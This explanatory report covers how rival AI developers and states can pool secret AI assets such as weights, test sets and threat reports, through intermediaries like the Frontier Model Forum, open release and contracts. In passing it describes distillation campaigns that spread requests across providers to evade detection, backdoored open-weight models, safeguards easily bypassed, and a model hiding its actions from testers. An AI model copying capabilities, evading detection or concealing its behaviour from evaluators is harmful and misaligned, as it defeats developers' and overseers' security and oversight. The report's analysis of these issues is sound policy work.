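# How rival AI developers and states can pool proprietary AI assets: intermediaries, open release, contracts and shared hardware

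## What rivals would pool, and why sharing is hard

A proprietary AI asset is something valuable that an AI developer or a state keeps secret, such as a trained model, the data it learned from or a record of attacks on it. Pooling means using two or more owners' assets for a joint result, whether or not the owners see each other's assets. For example, two hospitals pool their patient records when they train one diagnostic model on both sets, and two AI companies pool their security records when they share what they know about the same intruder.

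Leading AI developers seldom pool proprietary assets, but it happens. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three competitors had begun to share information about attempts to copy their models. They do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Each company stands to gain from the others' warnings, but each has to trust the others with information it would normally keep to itself. That trust is hard to establish, and most of the reasons predate AI.

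### The assets

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. Producing them takes months of engineering, large curated datasets and millions of dollars of computing, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve customers. Once produced, they can be copied by file transfer, and a competitor with a stolen copy could offer the same model to the same customers "at negligible marginal cost" or train it further for its own purposes.

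The gain from pooling training data is more gradual. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) describes a hypothetical city with a few taxi firms, each of which trains a scheduling model on its own records of demand and traffic. A firm that also had a competitor's records could avoid more traffic jams and reach customers sooner.

Algorithms here include training methods, along with the code and small tricks that make them work. A rival that learns a method skips the failed experiments that led to it.

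A test set is a collection of questions or tasks that a developer uses to measure a model. It is useful only while the people who train the model have not seen it, because a rival that has the questions can train on them and score highly without having a better model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the integrity of evaluation data and the prevention of model theft as open problems.

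Threat reports describe attacks on a developer's systems and how the developer detected them. Other developers can use these reports to block the same attacker before they lose anything, but an attacker who read them would learn what behavior to change. Developers therefore publish general lessons, as in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* of November 2026, and have good reason to share the details privately.

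Computing power differs from the other assets because borrowing a chip does not let a rival copy it. The rival gains capacity, for instance to finish a training run sooner. The secrets at risk are mostly the borrower's, since a machine's owner may be able to read the weights and data the borrower runs on it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes protected hardware, which would let developers keep control of secret weights while running them on machines they do not own. Spreading the work over many owners does not solve the problem. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), which describes such a system, acknowledges that decentralization only redistributes the need for trust.

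### Competitors, regulated firms and states

Direct competitors sell to the same customers, so one's gain is partly the other's loss. The effect is strongest where customers choose on quality and hardly consider price. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) gives search engines and recommendation services as examples. If one such firm shares data with a rival, the rival's predictions improve and it draws customers away from the firm that shared.

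Laws or supervisors limit how regulated firms, such as banks, hospitals and defence contractors, use and share data. Two hospitals in distant cities may be unable to exchange records even if they don't compete for patients. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's framework, such legal requirements rule out some agreements, however profitable, rather than lowering the profit from sharing. A firm may also have to keep its data in a particular country or building, in which case the model has to be brought to the data.

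Rival states compete over security more than over sales. They still pool assets when a project costs more than one of them can afford, or when a danger crosses borders. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the International Space Station and the fusion project ITER as examples of shared cost. It also notes that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

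Bucknall and colleagues see four dangers in joint work on AI safety. It may advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as a backdoor in jointly built software. They conclude that states will find it easier to agree on written protocols, and to research ways of verifying claims about AI systems, than to share infrastructure or evaluations. That is discouraging for pooling, because computing power and test sets are among the things that would be harder to share. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes something states might need, a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the weights they bring into it.

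The same two parties can have more than one of these relations. An American and a Chinese developer, for example, compete for customers and also belong to rival states. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), an advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

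### Why rivals share at all

Rivals sometimes share know-how despite these obstacles. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) studied eleven American steel minimill firms, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. Staff at ten of them told him that they routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some firms had trained a competitor's workers free of charge. The eleventh firm, Quanex, said that it had nothing to learn from the others. Von Hippel had added it to his sample because people in the industry named it as an exception. He could not check what the firms told him about their trading, but their detailed accounts agreed closely.

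Von Hippel explains this with simple arithmetic. Suppose that a piece of know-how earns a firm 5 if a competitor also has it, and 3 more if the firm alone has it. Two firms with one such piece each start at 8. If they swap, each has two shared pieces, worth 10 together. A firm that takes the other's piece and gives nothing back ends up with 13 and leaves the other with 5. Each firm is therefore tempted to cheat, but firms that expect to deal with each other again do better by cooperating. If the bonus for exclusive possession rises from 3 to 7, each firm starts at 12 and a swap still yields 10, so trading stops. Aerospace engineers described this change to von Hippel and his students. They exchanged know-how freely in ordinary times, stopped when a competition for a large government contract drew near, and resumed after the award.

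Frontier model weights are at the far end of this scale. According to *CloakLM*, the trained model is the entire product for many providers. Nearly all of its value therefore comes from being the only one to have it, and a swap like the steel engineers' would destroy most of the value of what each side brought.

Rivals have more room to agree on sharing training data, because they can divide it. In the model of Colin-Mourre and colleagues, a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its precision, the probability that a visiting customer accepts its offer. More data raises precision, and higher precision relative to competitors raises market share. They prove that if no firm yet receives all the data, some further exchange leaves every firm better off. They then construct a contract that gives each firm just enough data to raise everyone's precision by the same proportion. For example,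 if the larger of two firms goes from 80% to 88% precision, a smaller firm at 60% goes to 66%. Their relative market shares don't change, and both sell more. To keep this balance, the contract gives the largest firm all the data and smaller firms only part of it. A firm also can't gain by understating how much data it has.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including that all firms draw their data from the same kind of customers and are equally good at using it. More importantly, the model assumes there is "a central trusted entity" that receives a copy of each firm's dataset and hands out the agreed portions. Well-designed sharing terms can address the loss of customers, but the model doesn't cover how firms would come to trust that entity.

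### Arrow's disclosure problem

Secret information is hard to trade. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described a paradox in the demand for information: a buyer does not know what it is worth until he has it, but by then he "has in effect acquired it without cost". A developer offering a dataset can let the other side inspect it, and risk that it trains on the data without paying, or can ask it to pay before seeing the data. Arrow expected buyers to rely on rough guides, such as what similar information had been worth in the past, and to buy too little.

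Some evidence suggests that deals fail for this reason. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which proposes secure hardware as a way out of the paradox, cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding. Many partnerships never formed because the entrepreneur feared imitation and would not disclose the invention.

Leppälä, in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, disputes the paradox as Arrow stated it, arguing that a buyer can know in advance whether information is relevant. The buyer's doubt is then whether the seller is capable of acquiring the knowledge and reliable in disclosing it. This fits AI assets fairly well. A hospital can see the use of another hospital's fifty thousand chest scans without being shown one, and Tsoy and Konstantinov likewise assume that firms know the size and general make-up of each other's datasets, though not the contents.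 Leppälä's point makes the problem smaller, but a description can be false, so someone or something still has to check it without taking the data.

A buyer can also try a model before paying for it, by sending it questions and judging the answers. Even that gives something away, because a developer can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Arrow had already written that any productive use of information reveals at least part of it, and that employees who change firms spread it further. He thought legal property rights could be only a partial barrier.

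### The copy problem

Arrow's paradox arises before a deal, whereas the copy problem begins once the asset has changed hands. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines the copy problem as losing control over how information is used once it is shared, usually with no technical limit left to prevent misuse. Someone who lends a machine can ask for it back, but a borrower who returns a dataset may still have a copy. Stephenson and colleagues make the same point with Pythagoras, who could not have shown someone his theorem and then told them to forget it unless they paid. Trask and colleagues think that tools and laws can limit the harm, but that the copy problem "can never truly be solved".

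Sharing one piece of information often means sharing others with it. A driver's licence shown as proof of age also reveals a name and an address, and a developer who hands over a model's weights so that an outsider can test one ability hands over all its other abilities too. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds that a recipient cannot tell whether the sender altered the information first. A company that receives an audited model, for example, has no simple way to check that this is the model the auditors examined.

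Rivals can bring in a third party to hold and vouch for their secrets, but that party then knows more than anyone else and could misuse it all. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, since the third party itself needs oversight.

### What a sharer wants guaranteed

Suppose one developer wants to test its model on another developer's secret test set. The first developer owns the model's weights, the second owns the questions, and both want to know the score. They would like five guarantees before they run the test.

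- Inputs stay secret. The owner of the model never sees the questions, and the owner of the questions never sees the weights.
- Outputs reveal little. One overall score gives away almost nothing about the questions, whereas a separate mark for each question, over hundreds of runs, could give away a good deal. Trask and colleagues offer the bomb-sniffing dog as a model of restraint: it can signal that a bag is safe and nothing else about what is in it.
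- The agreed computation is the one run. The program scores the real model on the real questions and does nothing besides.
- Later use stays under control. Neither side can run the weights or the questions again next month for some other purpose without the owner's consent.
- Breaches come to light. If anyone takes a copy, its owner finds out in time to react.

Trask and colleagues have technical names for most of these: input privacy, output privacy, output verification and, for control over later use, flow governance. They add input verification, which is proof that the other side's inputs come from a trusted source. Detection matters because legal action can begin only after somebody has noticed a breach. Stephenson and colleagues observe that an owner would have to monitor every possible use of the information to be sure of noticing one.

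The guarantees of secrecy and proof also conflict, because the more each side hides, the less the other can check.

### How much risk a party can accept: an illustration

No arrangement delivers all five guarantees perfectly, and a party has to decide how much risk it can live with. The following sum, with invented numbers, is only an illustration. Let V be what a party gains from the pool and R what its rival gains. Let c be the share of the rival's gain that the party loses because the two compete. Let q be the chance that someone takes the party's asset, and L the loss if that happens. The party should join if

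V − cR − qL > 0,

which is the same as saying that q must be below (V − cR) / L. Take V = R = 10 and L = 100.

| c: share of the rival's gain that the party loses | q must stay below |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (the rival's gain helps the party) | 15% |
| 0 (the parties do not compete) | 10% |
| 0.6 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 1% |
| 1 (the party loses all that the rival gains) | no value is low enough |

Two parties that do not compete can accept a one-in-ten chance of losing the asset, while competitors with c = 0.6 can accept only one in twenty-five for the same asset and the same benefit. Competition therefore makes a pool less profitable and also raises the level of security it needs, until at c = 1 no security is good enough. Similarly, firms in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model have more reason to share when their products are less alike.

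A rival's gain can also benefit the party that shares. Permissive action links are an example, since a Soviet Union less prone to nuclear accidents was also good for the United States. Sharing threat reports comes close to this when two developers face the same attacker.

The loss L matters as much as c. If L were 1,000 instead of 100, the limits for c = 0 and c = 0.6 would fall to 1% and 0.4%. L is plausibly very large for model developers. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026), US officials estimate that American AI companies lose billions of dollars in profits a year to unauthorised copying.

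The formula covers only a single decision, whereas the steel engineers could punish a cheat the next time he called. It also treats a small chance of disaster as equal to a certain but moderate loss, which a government guarding a military secret may well refuse to do. Finally, it depends on q, which nobody knows in practice.

### Five ways to supply the trust

Rivals have four main ways to supply the missing trust, and a fifth meant to make trust unnecessary. A trusted intermediary receives secrets from several parties and returns only an agreed result. Under open release, the owner publishes the asset for anyone to use, which amounts to setting q at 1 and makes sense only if the loss is small compared with the gain. Under a contract, the parties promise to use each other's assets only in agreed ways and face penalties for a breach. With a shared hardware root of trust, they rely on a secret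 key that a chip's maker builds into the chip, which lets the chip produce signed proof of the code it is running. The fifth way is to use cryptography that computes a joint result without revealing the inputs, or to divide control of an asset so that no party can use it alone.

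## The case for a trusted intermediary

The simplest way to score one developer's model on another developer's secret test set is to give both to a third party, which runs the test, reports the score and keeps everything else secret. This takes no new technology, and the two developers never have to meet. But they must trust that the third party's staff will keep quiet and that nobody will break into its computers.

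AI developers already trust intermediaries with some of their secrets. They pass security reports to one another through the Frontier Model Forum, and they let government institutes test their models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but have not decided whether it will test models itself.

### From submission to result

An exchange starts with an agreement on what members may send. The members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed theirs in March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers vulnerabilities, such as prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and threats, such as the methods of a particular attacker. It also covers "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such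 as helping someone build biological weapons. Sharing is voluntary and restricted to members.

An intermediary's staff can compare members' submissions and pass on only what the others need. Suppose three developers each investigate any customer who sends more than 10,000 suspicious requests a day. A company that wants to copy their models sends 7,000 to each, so none of them investigates. If all three send their records of suspicious requests to the intermediary, its staff can see that the same payment card was used for all 21,000 daily requests. They can send back only a warning about that card, so no developer learns who the others' customers are or how much traffic they handle.

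Real copiers behave much like this. The NSA, CISA and the FBI found that Chinese AI companies spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection at any single point, and automatically switch routes when a provider tries to block them.

The Frontier Model Forum has published little about how its staff handle members' reports before passing them on. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions "legal and technical infrastructure" for keeping exchanges confidential and protecting intellectual property, but doesn't explain which staff may read a report or whether they remove the sender's name. It is clearer about the results. Members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and the Forum has used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

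Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum's work, according to its *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists small revenues of $2 million for the first year and $3 million for the second. The report also lists six board members, one from each company, most of them in policy jobs. The companies that supply the secrets therefore also oversee how the Forum handles them.

### Why rivals might want a third party

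Intermediaries are available now. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee as the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026) argued that building on existing relationships "will be faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch". Even so, the Forum took twenty months from its launch to reach a signed agreement. It spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what they could share and what legal protection they needed.

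An intermediary can also exercise judgement. A person measuring a model's hacking skill may notice that the model hides what it is doing and ask for another test, whereas a program returns only the result specified beforehand. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay Hassabis published in July 2026 as head of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body with that kind of freedom. It would revise its tests perhaps every quarter and "adapt to the biggest risks as they are identified".

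Someone also has to judge what to pass on, because no formula can determine how widely to share a new and surprising finding. In March 2025 the Forum proposed that developers sort the results of biological safety tests into three tiers, publishing some, sharing others only with trusted experts, and keeping the rest private.

Finally, an intermediary spares rivals direct contact. Engineers from two competing companies who compare notes are likely to learn more than either employer intended, and the employers may face problems under competition law. A third party can pass on only the relevant information. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped notify the researchers at other firms who needed to know.

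American aviation uses an intermediary in this way. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near-misses from pilots and air traffic controllers. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, pays for the system but leaves the reports to NASA, because pilots are reluctant to confess errors to an agency that can take away their licences. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, then publish the reports and alert the authorities to hazards. They have received well over a million reports, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. AI secrets are harder to pool, however, because they are commercially useful to rivals in a way that a pilot's mistake seldom is.

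### The exchange on copying attempts

The exchange between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Bloomberg Law reported is the clearest case of direct competitors using an intermediary. Meserole told Congress that distillation worries all three because it transfers a model's abilities to the copy but not its safeguards. If the copier releases the result openly, any criminal can use it.

Because the three companies face the same copiers, a company that warns a rival also helps itself, and the warning reveals little about how it builds its models. This makes threat reports among the easiest assets to pool, so the companies' willingness to share them is only weak evidence that they would trust the Forum with weights or training data.

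It is also unclear how well the exchange works. The Forum reports that shared information has helped members improve the security of their models, but its update gives no count of campaigns detected or accounts closed. In September 2026 the American security agencies said the Chinese campaigns were still under way. The campaigns might have been larger without the exchange, but no published figures show whether they would have been.

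The Forum intends to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. That would make the exchange more useful, since someone copying models can move to a provider that doesn't receive the warnings. It would also include companies that have no seat on the board.

### Government testers

Developers give governments access to the models themselves, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute. The British institute also builds its own tests. Meserole cites one, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, which a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved. OpenAI supplied the model and the institute the test, much as in the example of the secret test set, except that here the third party owned one of the assets.

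The terms on which outside testers get access to AI models favour the developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that companies grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. A tester who publishes something unwelcome may not get access to the next model. Voluntary access has been a reasonable way to begin, because developers would probably share less, or at least argue more, if they were compelled. But an intermediary that depends on the goodwill of the company it tests is in a weak position to vouch for that company to its rivals.

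Developers can also brief officials informally. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes companies voluntarily reporting a new capability or early findings from attacks on their own models, and calls for clearer protections for companies that do this.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis wanted something between an industry club and a government agency. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms, is funded by them, and is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In his proposal, developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The rules would apply only to frontier models, identified by their benchmark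 scores.

Industry would provide most of the body's funding, while independent experts and open-source representatives would sit on its board. The developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret. It would then hold two kinds of valuable secrets: unreleased models and test sets.

The White House considered the idea. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version under the SEC. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against such a body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

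The companies went ahead anyway. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that report by 李 (Li Jia), lists the planned functions. The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises, and certify independent auditors.

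In late September, the working group had not decided whether the Authority should run its own tests or what its membership rules would be. Some members thought that CAISI lacked the resources to test ever more complex models and wanted to supplement its testing, but nobody had settled how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work. Stan found no account of what enforcement powers the Authority would have. The planners expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations, though these developers could come under the standards if their models reached the threshold.

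If the Authority tests models itself, it will hold the secrets of several competitors at once. If it only certifies auditors, the secrets will go to the auditing firms, perhaps a different one for each developer. Using separate firms would limit the damage from any one leak but make results harder to compare, because no single tester would have seen all the models.

### Capture by the founders

An intermediary funded by its members may come to serve their interests. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, once its head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which examined FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". In the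 first year, FINRA labelled none, while SLCG counted at least 13 that qualified. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it has an interest in finding fault, but the fact that FINRA labelled no brokerages doesn't depend on SLCG's judgement.

Defenders can point to FINRA's board, on which public governors must outnumber industry representatives. The Council on Foreign Relations considers this insufficient because public governors' interests can shift over time. It would prefer to let companies pay for shared testing equipment but use no AI company's money to decide what "safe" and "tested" mean. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a clear timetable for making participation compulsory.

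Control by the founders has an advantage for a pool of secrets, though. Each member of the Forum has a director on the board and can stop submitting reports if it dislikes how the staff handle them, which is part of why six competitors submit anything. Companies that had no part in founding the body have less reason to trust it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. If testing became compulsory, Cohere might have to hand an unreleased model to a body that its largest rivals had set up and paid for. It would have reason to worry about the model's confidentiality as well as the fairness of the standards.

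Hassabis's original design offered Cohere some protection, since a federal agency would have supervised the oversight body. This second layer of oversight is the usual answer to the recursive oversight problem that Trask and colleagues describe. The three companies' current plan has no such layer, and they have not yet announced a replacement.

### One place to break into

The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become "one of the world's highest-value espionage targets". FINRA's experience doesn't show how to manage this risk, because its examinations of brokers have never produced national security secrets.

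Collecting secrets in one place can make theft more likely even if the intermediary is as well defended as its members. Suppose that breaking into any of these organisations costs a thief 150 and succeeds half the time, and that one developer's secrets are worth 100 to the thief. An attack on a single developer brings in 50 on average and isn't worth the cost. An attack on an intermediary that holds the secrets of six developers brings in 300. To be as safe as its members, the intermediary would have to be much better protected than they are. (These numbers are invented too.)

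The obvious way for an intermediary to limit the damage from a theft is to hold less. Someone who stole threat reports from an exchange would learn which attacks the developers had noticed. That would help an attacker, but the reports are far less valuable than a model. The Forum has revenue of $3 million a year, so it is wise to stay with reports.

Testers can also query a model remotely while its weights stay on the developer's servers. But the developer's engineers could then read the test questions, so a rival that owns the test set may refuse. The parties need either an intermediary to hold both the model and the test set, or a technical way to keep the questions hidden.

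### Staff who move to a rival

An intermediary can delete a file after a test, but its staff will remember what they saw. The people most able to test frontier models increasingly work in the private sector, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so many testers are likely to come from developers and later return to them. Companies already fight over what departing employees take with them. Kahn reports that Apple, which accuses OpenAI of taking its trade secrets, has sent letters to about 40 former employees who now work at OpenAI. OpenAI denies the claims. An intermediary's former tester might know about several companies' unreleased models, which would make the tester attractive to each of those companies.

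Barring people with ties to a developer also makes it harder to find qualified leaders and advisers, because few people understand the field well enough without having worked closely with some part of it. The Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, who became director instead, resigned after about three months, leaving the centre under an acting head. The planned Authority faces the same difficulty. 李 lists Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, among the possible scientific advisers, but notes that the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

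A waiting period before a tester may join a competitor would help, although it would make the job harder to fill. The intermediary could also limit each tester to one company's material. That reduces what any one person can take, but someone still has to compare requests across companies to notice a copier who has spread them over all of them.

### Third parties with interests of their own

A government tester is rarely neutral, since the same government may regulate the developer, buy from it or find a use for its secrets. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that American officials, fearing cyberattacks, improvised regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A developer that volunteers a worrying discovery may therefore give the government grounds to restrict its product. Meserole also asked Congress to clarify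 when information that companies voluntarily give agencies could become public.

Intelligence agencies pose a further problem. A test showing that a model can break into widely used software would help both those who want to repair the software and those who want to spy through it. The Council on Foreign Relations fears that a testing body could become an arm of the intelligence services without the protections that normally apply to them. But if the agencies stay out altogether, dangerous capabilities may go unexamined until an adversary finds them.

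NASA's role in aviation suggests a partial solution, separating the people who receive reports from those who impose penalties. This separation is harder to apply to AI. A pilot's near-miss can usually wait for analysis, but a model that can attack a power grid may require action before its release, so whoever discovers that ability will have to tell someone with the authority to act.

An industry body avoids some of these problems, but its owners compete with the companies it tests. Neither kind of body is readily accepted in other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations expects even allied governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body, funded by industry, as the judge of international standards. A Chinese developer would have even less reason to send it an unreleased model.

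## The case for open release

Open release avoids the problem of trust between rivals by making the asset public. A Chinese developer that would never send an unreleased model to an American testing body can still download Ergo, whose weights Amazon published on 1 December 2026, without telling Amazon its secrets or who it is. Giving up secrecy is worthwhile for some assets, but usually not for the ones that rivals would most like to get from each other.

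### What an owner can publish

How much an owner gives up depends on what it publishes.

| Published asset | What a rival can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, train it further and, if the licence allows, sell access to it |
| Training code | Use the same methods and skip the failed experiments, given enough data and chips |
| Training data | Train its own model on the data, or search the data for the causes of a flaw |
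| Test set | Measure its own models in the same way, or train on the questions and inflate its score |
| Safety method | Make its own models safer, or look for ways around the owner's safeguards |
| Protocol (a written procedure, for instance for testing a model) | Follow the same steps and compare results, without learning about the owner's models |

Developers often publish several of these together. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in summer 2026, it also published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

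Most models that people call open are open-weight models, meaning anyone may download the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code. It places the chipmaker NVIDIA's Nemotron models in between, because NVIDIA publishes much but not all of the data. Full openness is rare. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outside that sample, one exception is a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

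*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam et al., 2026) describes training as a network of steps, each of which turns materials, such as a collection of text or an earlier set of weights, into new ones. It defines a model as "fully open and sovereign" only if all the materials and steps that led to its weights are public. If a company improves another developer's open-weight model and publishes all its own work, the resulting model still doesn't qualify unless the original developer also published its data and methods. The definition doesn't require tracing materials back beyond datasets that researchers commonly use.

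Rivals can agree to an open-weight release much more easily than to full openness, because the developer shares the finished model but keeps the materials used to build it, such as training data and code.

### No one to trust, and no one who can cut off access

A company that has downloaded a model doesn't depend on anybody's discretion, unlike one that uses an intermediary. It can run the model on its own machines and send nothing back to the developer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute lists this among the benefits of open weights, along with the fact that a provider cannot change or withdraw a model its users already have.

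This wish for independence motivates Project Greenhouse, which Lin and colleagues run at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They point to 12 June 2026, when Anthropic suspended all customers' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the US government ordered it to restrict access by foreign nationals. The government later lifted the restrictions. A German bank that relied on Fable 5 would have suddenly lost access to it, which would not have happened with a downloaded model that the bank ran itself.

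Lin and colleagues think open weights alone don't give users enough control. The original developer may stop publishing new versions or change the licence, and users can't rebuild the model differently without the developer's data and methods. The model may also contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes it misbehave in response to a particular trigger. Running the model on an isolated machine doesn't remove the backdoor, and further training may correct every behaviour the user tests but miss the one the backdoor causes. With the training data, outsiders can look for the material that created the backdoor, remove it and retrain the model.

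The project's first result is Gaggle, a family of small models that sort search results by relevance. Lin and colleagues trained them from scratch on public data, mostly with a handful of chips, and found them competitive with similar models built on open weights. They concede that competing with a large AI company across coding, reasoning and other general abilities would be unrealistic. They also note that openness doesn't guarantee control, since an organisation may have every file and still lack the chips or expertise to use them. Gaggle is a good argument for independence in narrow tasks, but it offers little evidence about pooling secrets, because its training data was already public.

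Publication also makes cooperation look less like collusion. Cohere's Aidan Gomez called the founders of the planned standards body a cartel. That charge would be harder to make if they published their tests and methods so that Cohere could use them. Delgado Fernandez, Brennecke and colleagues suggest in *Federated Learning* (2023) that companies that train a model together could publish it to ease competition-law concerns, but add that nobody knows how the authorities would respond.

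### Rivals building an open model together

In the Nemotron Coalition, AI companies, some of them competitors, are trying to pool assets and publish the result. NVIDIA (2026) announced it in March with eight other members, including the French developer Mistral AI and Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. NVIDIA and Mistral are to build the first base model together on NVIDIA's computers. The other members are to contribute data, tests and expertise for its further training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, plans to supply evaluation datasets, and the Indian company Sarvam brings its work on local languages. All the members will continue developing their own products.

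The coalition is still unproven. Its first model is meant to underpin the Nemotron 4 family, whose first member was due in early 2027, according to a December report (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models*).

NVIDIA has an unusual reason to give a model away, since it sells the chips people will run it on. The coalition's smaller members get a better starting point for their own products than they could afford alone. Each can also decide what to contribute, so none has to hand over the asset its business depends on. But publishing the finished model doesn't settle who may see the contributions. If Cursor supplies a private test set, it has to trust the model's trainer with the questions. The coalition therefore still needs an intermediary or a contract for the contributions, though not for the finished model.

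### What the owner cannot take back

A company that sells access to a model could lose most of its income by publishing the weights. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that cheap open models will turn AI models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading developers' profit margins.

The loss is also permanent. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, warned that open release has no "undo" function. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and a user who wants to exploit the flaw has good reason to keep the old one. Users can also remove the safeguards or train the model further to give it harmful abilities that it lacked when the developer tested it.

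Open release gives the model to hostile users along with everyone else. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the nonprofit SaferAI found similar weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2. That model refused none of SaferAI's dangerous hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

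Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, but they need time to do it. Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

### The free-rider problem

Open release rewards companies that use what others publish and publish nothing themselves. Suppose companies A and B each have a secret training method, and each would gain 5 from using the other's. A company that publishes its method loses 3, because its competitor's product improves and wins some of its customers. With these invented numbers, each company gains 2 if both publish. If only A publishes, A loses 3 and B gains 5.

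| | B publishes | B keeps its secret |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
| **A keeps its secret** | A gets 5, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

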